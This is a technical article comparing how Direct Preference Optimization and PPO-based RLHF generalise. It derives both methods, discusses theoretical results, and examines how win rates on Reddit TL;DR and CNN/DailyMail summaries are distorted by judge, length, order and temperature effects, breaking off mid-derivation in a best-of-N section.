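# Do policies trained directly on preference pairs generalise as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model? Evidence from summarisation and other held-out data

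## The two training methods and what it means for them to generalise

Developers usually finish training a language model with human judgements. People mark the better of two responses to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to write more like the preferred responses. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a second network, called a reward model, to the judgements, and then train the language model by trial and error to earn high scores from it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a method, DPO, that trains the language model on the judgements themselves with an ordinary classification loss and needs no reward model.

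DPO is simpler and needs less computation, but it is harder to say what disadvantages it has, if any. Users send a deployed model requests for which nobody has compared responses, and Rafailov and colleagues listed DPO's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, compared with learning from an explicit reward, among the questions that needed more study. The two methods have the same solution in theory, so understanding the question requires some mathematics.

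### Policies and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so this literature treats the language model as a policy and each response as an action.

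The model is first pre-trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on a much narrower dataset of prompts paired with expert-written responses. Preference training starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the reference model, which the policy should stay close to.

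A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the first response as the winner, $y_w$, and the second as the loser, $y_l$, but does not record how much better the winner is.

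Preference labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people hired to compare summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, compared with 50% by chance. Any method that learns from such labels needs to treat preferences as probabilistic.

### Fitting the reward model

Both methods take that from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

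$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly.

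The model assumes that all responses can be scored on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences are sometimes circular. Both training methods make this assumption, so its failure doesn't favour either one. A more useful property for what follows is that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the model's predictions.

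To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took their SFT model and added a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it to make the labels probable, that is, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. The loss falls as the winner's score rises above the loser's. One pass over the data was enough. They also repeated the training with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data, because the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the new layer affected the result.

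### Training the policy with PPO

Next comes the policy. The objective is to write responses that score well while staying near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another (here it is the average of $\log \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses), and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues, who used a $\beta$ of 0.05, give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. When they let an earlier policy drift further and further, labellers at first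 liked its summaries more and then less, although the predicted scores kept rising.

Responses consist of discrete tokens, so nobody can simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017) developed on simulated robots and Atari games.

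In each round of PPO, the current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. Comparing the reward with that estimate gives each token's advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. The optimiser then makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one.

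Reusing a batch saves samples, but it can also push the policy much too far on the strength of a few of them. PPO therefore compares each token's new probability with its probability at the start of the round. Call the ratio $\rho_t$. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. After the update, PPO discards the batch and samples new responses from the changed policy, which makes it an online method.

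This is also why PPO takes so much compute. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model, a policy and a value function that were all the same size, and training also needed a reference model. Reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeekMath, removes the value network, which is typically as large as the policy according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward normalised by the group's mean and standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

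### Deriving DPO from the same objective

DPO starts from the observation that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution:

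$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is at least zero, and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability raised or lowered according to its reward.

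Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, because the partition function $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, there are about $10^{245}$ different sequences of 48 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

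The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtract one from the other and $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that contains two language models and no reward model. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and leave out the term that cancels. What is left of the reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the logarithm of one model's probability divided by the other's. This is the implicit reward:

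$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Ask the policy to make the observed labels probable, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. Anyone with a DPO policy and its reference model can use the implicit reward to score a response, as they would with a reward model.

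Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, for one preference pair, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats (natural-log units) and lowered that of the rejected response by 3 nats. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected response is about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.62$, or 0.47. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A 90% prediction would require a margin of 2.2, which at this $\beta$ is a gap of 22 nats between the two log-ratios.

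The size of each update depends on how wrong the implicit reward is about the pair. Every pair has a weight of 0.5 before training, and in the example the weight has fallen to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate. The margin would also be 0.5 if the chosen response had lost 1 nat and the rejected one 6. The loss constrains the difference within a pair but not where the lost probability goes, which is one reason the two methods can behave differently on responses that the pairs do not include.

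DPO in its standard form is an offline method because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. These pairs are meant to be sampled from the reference model, but people often reuse public data instead. When the model that generated those data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to that model.

### Same optimum, different policies

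Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing the reward model with a ratio of probabilities does not restrict which preferences can be represented under the Bradley-Terry model. Under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits this model has an equivalent in log-ratio form, which differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Both functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and networks flexible enough to represent the truth, RLHF and DPO both end at $\pi^*$.

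Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when those conditions fail. If data is still unlimited but the policy network cannot represent $\pi^*$, RLHF finds the best policy that the network can represent, because it learns the right reward and maximises it directly. DPO can miss that policy, because the policy that best predicts the labels need not be the one with the highest reward. If the policy network can represent $\pi^*$ but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF optimises the wrong target and DPO recovers $\pi^*$. If both networks are inadequate, either method can do better.

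They also tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), freezing parts of the networks to weaken them. RLHF beat online DPO, a variant that draws fresh pairs during training, when the policy was weak, and lost to it when the reward model was weak. The model is small by current standards, and the "true" preferences came from another network. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that either method is better in general.

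Real preference data are finite, so the two methods face different learning problems even if both networks have enough capacity. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a DPO policy has to spread the same judgement over individual tokens, so its probability for each token must reflect how the reference model would be likely to continue. Shi and colleagues argue that this can turn a simple target into a complicated one. For example, people may judge summaries by a handful of features, but the token-by-token version of that judgement also depends on how the reference model tends to write.

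The proof covers an artificial case with two-token responses, where $k$ out of $d$ features matter and there are $n$ preference pairs. The squared error of the learned reward shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's cannot shrink faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the faster rate is for an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is generally hard to compute. The practical alternative is only guaranteed a rate of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, and the lower bound on DPO holds only once $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more. In that range the practical guarantee is looser than $d/n$, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the practical method.

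Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to practice than their proof. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same GPT-2 Large starting point on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. As the data shrank, the reward models ranked responses better than the DPO policies did.

More data may narrow the difference or reverse it. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the two methods when rewards are linear and policies come from a matching simple class. Shi and colleagues summarise its bounds as scaling with $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF's error and $d_P/n$ for DPO's, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of parameters in the reward model and the policy, and $n$ is the amount of data. DPO's error falls faster as $n$ grows, but it starts higher if the policy has many more parameters than the reward model, as it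 often does.

The two methods also differ in how they constrain the policy during training. PPO applies the KL penalty at every step. In a survey, the independent researchers Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO's constraint holds only at the final optimum, not on the way there, and they think this is why DPO overfits more easily. Their explanation is plausible but not settled.

These results all concern prompts from the training distribution. On prompts from another distribution, $\pi^*$ is still well defined given the true reward, but neither loss constrains the trained policy to match it. The policy's behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network extrapolates from its training, which we can only learn by testing it.

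### Four kinds of held-out test

Held-out data are test inputs that were not used in preference training, and they can be new in different ways. The easiest test uses new prompts from the same source. For a policy trained on Reddit posts, researchers set some posts aside and test how well the policy summarises them. These posts have the same kinds of subjects, style and length as the training posts, so a failure here points to overfitting.

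A new domain is a harder test. The task is still summarisation, but the inputs are, for example, news articles or legal contracts instead of Reddit posts. This is what people usually mean by domain shift. It can hurt a policy that has learned habits that happen to work on Reddit, such as assuming that the writer wants advice.

Responses from a different model also test generalisation, mainly that of the reward model (or DPO's implicit reward). The prompts can be familiar, but the scorer has to rank responses from a source that did not supply its training pairs. In a version of this test that used human editors, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, against 84.1% for a separate group of people. Throughout PPO training, the reward model has to score responses from a changing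 source, because the policy keeps being updated. DPO's training pairs can also come from a different model. For example, Rafailov and colleagues trained their summarisation policy on comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected with a different, though similarly trained, SFT model.

Finally, a policy trained on preferences about summaries can be tested on a new task, such as answering questions or writing code. This is the least predictable of these tests because the preferences themselves may not carry over, as when a reader who likes short summaries wants a long explanation.

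Published experiments often mix these tests. When a policy trained on Reddit posts is tested on news articles, the subjects are new and the inputs are longer, so we can't tell from a low score alone which change caused it.

The usual score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's response to a stated alternative. The judge may be a person or another language model, and the alternative may be a human-written reference summary or another policy's output. A win rate of 50% means only that the policy is on par with that particular alternative.

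The generalisation gap is a policy's score on the training domain minus its score on the new one. It can be misleading on its own. Suppose one policy wins 60% of comparisons on Reddit, the training domain, and 45% on news, while another wins 50% and 40%. The second has the smaller gap, 10 points against 15, but is worse on both domains. A claim that one method "generalises better" could mean that it has a smaller gap, as the second policy does here, or that it scores higher on the new domain, as the first does.

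### The Reddit and news datasets

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of text. The first is TL;DR, which in raw form has about 3 million Reddit posts that users summarised themselves. It is named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which introduces the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that a general reader might not understand, which left 287,790. For supervised training, they kept only the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and held out about 5% of these.

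They used the larger set for reinforcement learning, since PPO needs prompts but no reference summaries, whereas DPO can only use prompts that come with labelled pairs. They also released human judgements on 64,832 pairs of summaries, the preference data that Rafailov and colleagues later used for DPO.

TL;DR covers a narrower range of topics than its size suggests. One forum, r/relationships, supplies 54% of the filtered training posts, and about two thirds of the dataset concerns relationships in some way. In a typical short example, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Stiennon and colleagues worried that their policies might specialise in relationship advice, which a test on news can help check.

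That test used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with reference summaries. Both the articles and the summaries are longer than those on Reddit. The Reddit-trained policies wrote summaries with about half as many tokens, on average, as models trained on the news summaries did. They could also read only the first 512 tokens of an article, while a model trained on the news data could read 1,999. This limit is probably less of a handicap than it sounds, because news stories put the main facts first.

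The last point is also why Stiennon and colleagues chose not to train on news. The first three sentences of a news article already make a strong summary, and the study's labellers preferred them to the dataset's reference summaries. Copying did poorly on Reddit posts. Win rates against the reference summaries are therefore not directly comparable between news and Reddit, because a gap between them partly reflects the difference in reference summaries.

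## How summaries are scored and what the scores miss

### From word overlap to model judges

To compute a win rate, a judge has to read both summaries, which is slow and expensive if the judge is a person. For years, researchers avoided this by counting how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, usually with a family of scores called ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. If the reference is "The council rejected the plan", the false summary "The council approved the plan" shares four of five words and two of four word pairs with it, so it scores 0.8 on ROUGE-1 and 0.5 on ROUGE-2. The true summary "Councillors turned it down" scores zero on both because it shares no words with the reference.

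Stiennon and colleagues measured how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary their labellers preferred. It did so for about 57% of pairs from supervised models, which is hardly better than always picking the longer summary. For pairs from their largest PPO policy, the rate fell to 50%, which is chance, while the reward model still matched the labellers 62% of the time. ROUGE also scored the PPO policies slightly below the supervised models on Reddit posts, although people clearly preferred the PPO summaries, so it would be a poor way to choose between DPO and PPO.

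Language models now do most of the judging. Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Reddit post and two summaries, one of them from the policy, in random order and labelled A and B. GPT-4 wrote one sentence comparing the summaries, then gave the letter of the better one. They reported how often the policy's summary won across many posts. When the other summary was a human reference, the prompt did not identify it as human-written.

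Model judges make mistakes that a person would catch at once. In the same paper's dialogue test, a user asked for 7 plus 2. The dataset's preferred reply was "11", while the DPO policy answered nine and then rambled about "arithmetic prefixes". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate.

### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts to find out whether GPT-4's choices matched people's. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 had to choose the summary that better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt also required the summary to leave out unimportant or irrelevant details, and included the line "a good summary is both precise and concise". They tried the second prompt because GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

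The human raters were 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, and each had 25 pairs of summaries to compare. One summary in each pair came from the PPO policy at temperature 0, which means it always picked the most probable next token ("greedy" sampling). The other came from the DPO policy, the SFT model, or the same PPO policy sampled with much more randomness.

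| Opponent of greedy PPO | Human judgements | Win rate, humans | Win rate, GPT-4 concise | Win rate, GPT-4 simple | Human-human agreement | GPT-4-human agreement (concise / simple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% | 65% | 67% / 70% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% | not measured | 79% / 77% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% | 87% | 85% / 86% |

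Volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to those from greedy PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won under the concise prompt but PPO won under the simple one, so the winner depended on the prompt's wording. The concise prompt gave a win rate closer to the volunteers', even though they had answered the simple prompt's question.

GPT-4 agreed with individual raters slightly more often under the simple prompt than under the concise one (70% against 67%), yet its overall win rate was further from the human one. This can happen because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. If all the figures come from the same judgements, then under the simple prompt GPT-4 chose PPO where the person chose DPO about 20% of the time, and did the reverse about 10% of the time. Under the concise prompt, the two figures would be roughly 18% and 15%. The concise prompt led to more disagreements, but its win rate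 was closer to the human one because they were more evenly split.

The concise prompt seems a reasonable choice for Rafailov and colleagues' main results, but they chose it using the same human judgements that they cite to show it works, so its agreement with people may be slightly overstated. In all three comparisons and under both prompts, GPT-4 also favoured greedy PPO more than people did. If this bias holds for other Reddit posts, GPT-4's scores understate how well DPO does against greedy PPO.

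The agreement rates also depend partly on how lopsided each comparison was. Agreement was 87% in the third comparison, but the greedy summaries won 83% of the time, and two raters choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 72% of pairs. For the DPO comparison, chance agreement would be 51% and actual agreement was 65%, which is low but not unusual. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time on summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 60% (±6 points) on summaries from the PPO policy of the same size, perhaps because good summaries are harder to tell apart.

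### How precise is 58%?

The results table in the DPO paper describes the 272 as respondents, but the appendix makes clear that they are judgements. The researchers drew 150 pairs at random and assigned two volunteers to each. One volunteer did not respond, which left 275 judgements, and dropping the few ties left 272. If these were independent, the standard error of the win rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{272}} \approx 0.030$$

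or 3 points, giving a 95% interval of about 52% to 64%.

The judgements aren't independent, because most pairs have two. A second judgement of the same pair adds less information than a judgement of a new pair. If it added none, $n$ would be 150, the standard error would be 4 points, and the interval would run from 50% to 66%. The 65% agreement between raters implies a modest correlation, which puts the standard error at around 3.4 points. So the human preference for DPO is probably real, but it could be very small. This calculation covers only chance variation in which posts and raters the study drew. Retraining either policy with a different random seed could shift the result further.

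GPT-4's 54% and 47% are both within about one and a half standard errors of 50%. On this evidence, GPT-4 rated the two policies as nearly tied, and changing the prompt switched its preference in a net ten or so of the 150 pairs. A published lead of a few points for DPO or PPO could easily depend on the prompt's wording.

The human study covered only Reddit posts. For news articles, Rafailov and colleagues used the same prompt with "forum post" changed to "news article", and assumed that GPT-4 would judge news summaries as well as it judged summaries of Reddit posts. Later studies vary in how much they check their model judges against people. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) found that its model judge agreed with people 77.6% of the time on factuality but 63.2% on conciseness. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity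 Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used GPT-5-nano as its judge without a large-scale human check.

### Length

Longer summaries can include more of what matters, so liking them isn't always a mistake. But a policy that learns to write longer can gain on its rivals without getting better at deciding what to include. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons:

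$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure the quality of the two policies, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero predicts which policy would win if the summaries were equally long. This correction lowered the largest PPO policy's win rate against the Reddit references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

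Length matters even more on news. On a 7-point scale, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 and the reference summary 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. A similar correction for length lowered their predicted score to 5.68, which removed about four fifths of their lead.

Like the judge, the reward model can be biased towards longer summaries. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, so it can push the policy to write longer summaries than people want. If the judge also favours length, the win rate will hide this problem. DPO can also teach a policy to write longer summaries from the same preference pairs, but there is no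 reason to expect the two methods to increase length by the same amount, so a comparison between them should report the lengths.

Researchers have since built this correction into tests of chatbots. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the length-controlled win rate, introduced by Dubois and colleagues in 2024, which removes the length term from a regression on the judge's preferences. Models then gain less by padding their answers, and the results agree more closely with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. Another benchmark, AdapAlpaca, instead compares each response with a reference of similar length.

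These corrections can go too far. Suppose a reader prefers one summary because it includes the date of a court hearing that the other leaves out. Including the date also makes the summary longer, so the regression would attribute part of the preference to length. Reporting both the raw and the corrected win rates is safer than treating the corrected rate as the true one.

GPT-4's bias toward long summaries may not carry over to newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 for all of them, about a tenth of what studies from 2023 had reported. It warns that this may not hold for other tasks or prompts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found larger biases that differed between model families. When one response was a padded version of the other, Llama and two other judges favoured the longer one, with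 biases of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All of them usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. The two studies measured bias differently, so their numbers are hard to reconcile, and the best way to find out how a judge treats long summaries is to test it on summaries.

### Order of presentation

Some judges favour whichever summary comes first, or whichever comes last. Rafailov and colleagues randomised the order, which stops this bias from helping either policy on average but still makes real differences look smaller. If a judge goes by position in a fraction $q$ of cases and by quality in the rest, random ordering turns a true win rate of $w$ into $(1-q)w + q/2$. With $w$ at 70% and $q$ at 30%, the measured win rate is 64%. Detecting a real difference therefore takes more test posts.

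A stricter method is to ask the judge about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count only consistent answers. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method with nine small judge models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. The judges compared human summaries from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum with generated summaries, all about 100 words long. The more the generated summary overlapped with the human one, the more often the order decided the answer. Larger judges tended to pick the summary shown second, and smaller judges the one shown first.

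This is a particular problem when comparing DPO with PPO head to head, because both policies usually start from the same SFT model and can produce nearly the same summary of a post. Stronger judges seem less vulnerable. *Reliability without Validity* reports an order bias of only 0.004 for the recent model Kimi K2.5, though again on a different task.

### Sampling temperature

A policy assigns a probability to each possible next token. To pick one, the sampling code first divides the log-probabilities by a number the developers choose, called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the code draws tokens in proportion to the policy's probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most probable token.

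Sampling temperature alone had a large effect in the human study. People preferred the PPO policy at temperature 1 to the same policy at temperature 0 only 17% of the time, 33 points below an even split. In the same study, DPO's lead over PPO at temperature 0 was smaller, at 8 points above an even split.

If random sampling has a 1% chance of picking a seriously bad token at each step, a 48-token summary has a 38% chance of containing at least one. Training can affect how much probability a policy leaves on such tokens, so sampling temperature may hurt one method more than the other.

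A comparison at one shared temperature can therefore favour the method that suits that temperature. Researchers can instead use each policy's best temperature, as long as they don't choose it on the test data. For their news test, Rafailov and colleagues took the temperatures that had worked best on Reddit, 0 and 0.25, and reported both policies at each.

### Weak references

The reference summary can also distort a win rate. CNN/DailyMail's references were originally bullet-point highlights, so they can read like a list. Stiennon and colleagues told their labellers to give less weight to flow when judging news summaries. Rafailov and colleagues' GPT-4 prompt has no such instruction, which may favour summaries that flow well.

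The content of the reference summaries is a bigger problem than their style. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 articles and found 20 where labellers had scored the article's first three sentences at least 3 points above the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. In 10, the reference contained information that was not in the article, which looks like fabrication to a labeller who has read only the article. The reference beat the first three sentences by a similar margin in only 7 cases.

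The Reddit-trained policies didn't beat these references, so a competent model won't necessarily do so. On news, the largest PPO policy averaged 5.25 out of 7, below the references' 5.54, and the supervised model of the same size averaged 4.41. The PPO summaries were much shorter than the references, so some of the shortfall may come from length.

A weak reference affects DPO and PPO alike, so it shouldn't reverse their order by itself, but it can hide the difference between them. Suppose one policy's summaries score 0.5 higher than the other's in the Bradley-Terry model. Against a reference that scores the same as the weaker policy, the two win rates are 62% and 50%. Against a reference that scores 3 lower than the weaker policy, they are 97% and 95%. The gap in win rates shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2, although the gap in quality is the same. Comparing the two policies directly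 avoids this problem.

Recent studies disagree about how model summaries compare with human ones. Fang and colleagues' small judge models rarely chose the human summary, even when a 1-billion-parameter model had written the alternative. By contrast, human raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) ranked the human reference above each of five leading models' summaries 66% to 90% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did so 70% to 95% of the time when judging each other's summaries. The study used five other datasets, which include very long documents and texts in 24 languages.

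The difference could come from better judges, better references or both, and we can't tell which from these two studies. Liu and colleagues also asked for separate ratings of different qualities. People found the references more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher on coherence. Judges who are asked only which summary is better must decide for themselves how much fluency should count. Two policies with the same win rate could therefore have different strengths.

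### News articles in the pretraining data

When researchers train a policy on Reddit preferences and test it on news, the articles are new to preference training but may have appeared in the model's pretraining text. That text can include the news sites that published the articles beside their highlights. It may also include copies of CNN/DailyMail, which has been a public dataset for about a decade. Reddit posts raise the same concern. Few developers publish their pretraining data, so researchers usually don't know how much of either test set it contains.

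If a model was trained on these articles, the test measures something narrower than generalisation to unfamiliar text. The model may already have learned the style of news summaries, so preference training on Reddit only needs to preserve it. DPO and PPO policies built on the same base model share this advantage, so it shouldn't favour either method directly. It could still affect the comparison if one method moves the policy further from the base model and erases more of what it learned. The judge may also have been trained on the references, and it is hard to know whether that would bias it for or against them.

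One remedy is to use a model whose pretraining data anyone can inspect, which is why Karouzos and colleagues included OLMo-3-7B. Another is to use new text. When Liu and colleagues replaced the existing references with newly written summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. This could be because the old references had leaked into the pretraining data, or because the new writers were more careful. Articles published after the base model's pretraining data ends would give a cleaner test of DPO against PPO.

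## Results on unseen Reddit posts

The easiest held-out test uses unseen posts from TL;DR itself. In 2023, DPO did slightly better than PPO on it. A year later, two groups promoting other methods ran both as baselines, and PPO matched DPO in one study and did much better in the other. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well each group ran PPO.

### The 2023 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues started all their policies from the same SFT model, a version of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one policy with DPO, another with PPO, and a third, Preferred-FT, by imitating the preferred summary in each pair. Because the policies shared a starting point, differences between them come from the preference training.

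The preference pairs came from a different SFT model, which may have hurt DPO more than PPO because the PPO policy was trained on summaries it generated itself.

Each policy summarised posts from the TL;DR test set at temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 compared these summaries with the human reference summaries, using the concise prompt. DPO and PPO both did best at temperature 0, where DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. Preferred-FT, which learns to imitate good summaries, was hardly better than the SFT model.

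DPO's four-point lead is consistent with the head-to-head test described earlier, in which GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time, though with DPO sampled at a temperature of 0.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that wins 61% against the references should beat one that wins 57% against the same references about 54% of the time.

Higher sampling temperatures hurt PPO much more than DPO. At the highest temperatures tested, PPO could do as badly as the base GPT-J model, which had no summarisation training. This is a little surprising, because PPO trains on its own samples and so should learn to avoid tokens that ruin a summary. The drop may reflect a weak PPO run rather than a general property of PPO.

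### Best-of-N sampling

Rafailov and colleagues also included best-of-$N$ sampling, a baseline that helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates $N$ summaries of a post, and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. This involves no further training of the policy, so the result depends only on the reward model and on what the SFT model can already write. If best-of-$N$ beats PPO, the reward model was good enough to support a better policy than the one PPO found.

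DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N, which used a learned reward without PPO. This makes it harder to attribute DPO's whole lead to a bad PPO run.

But best-of-N is a limited substitute for PPO, since it can't move far from the SFT model. Suppose no two summaries tie, and let $u$ be the winner's quantile in the SFT model's distribution of scores. The winner of $N$ draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, so its KL divergence from the SFT model is

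$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log (N u^{N-1})\big] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

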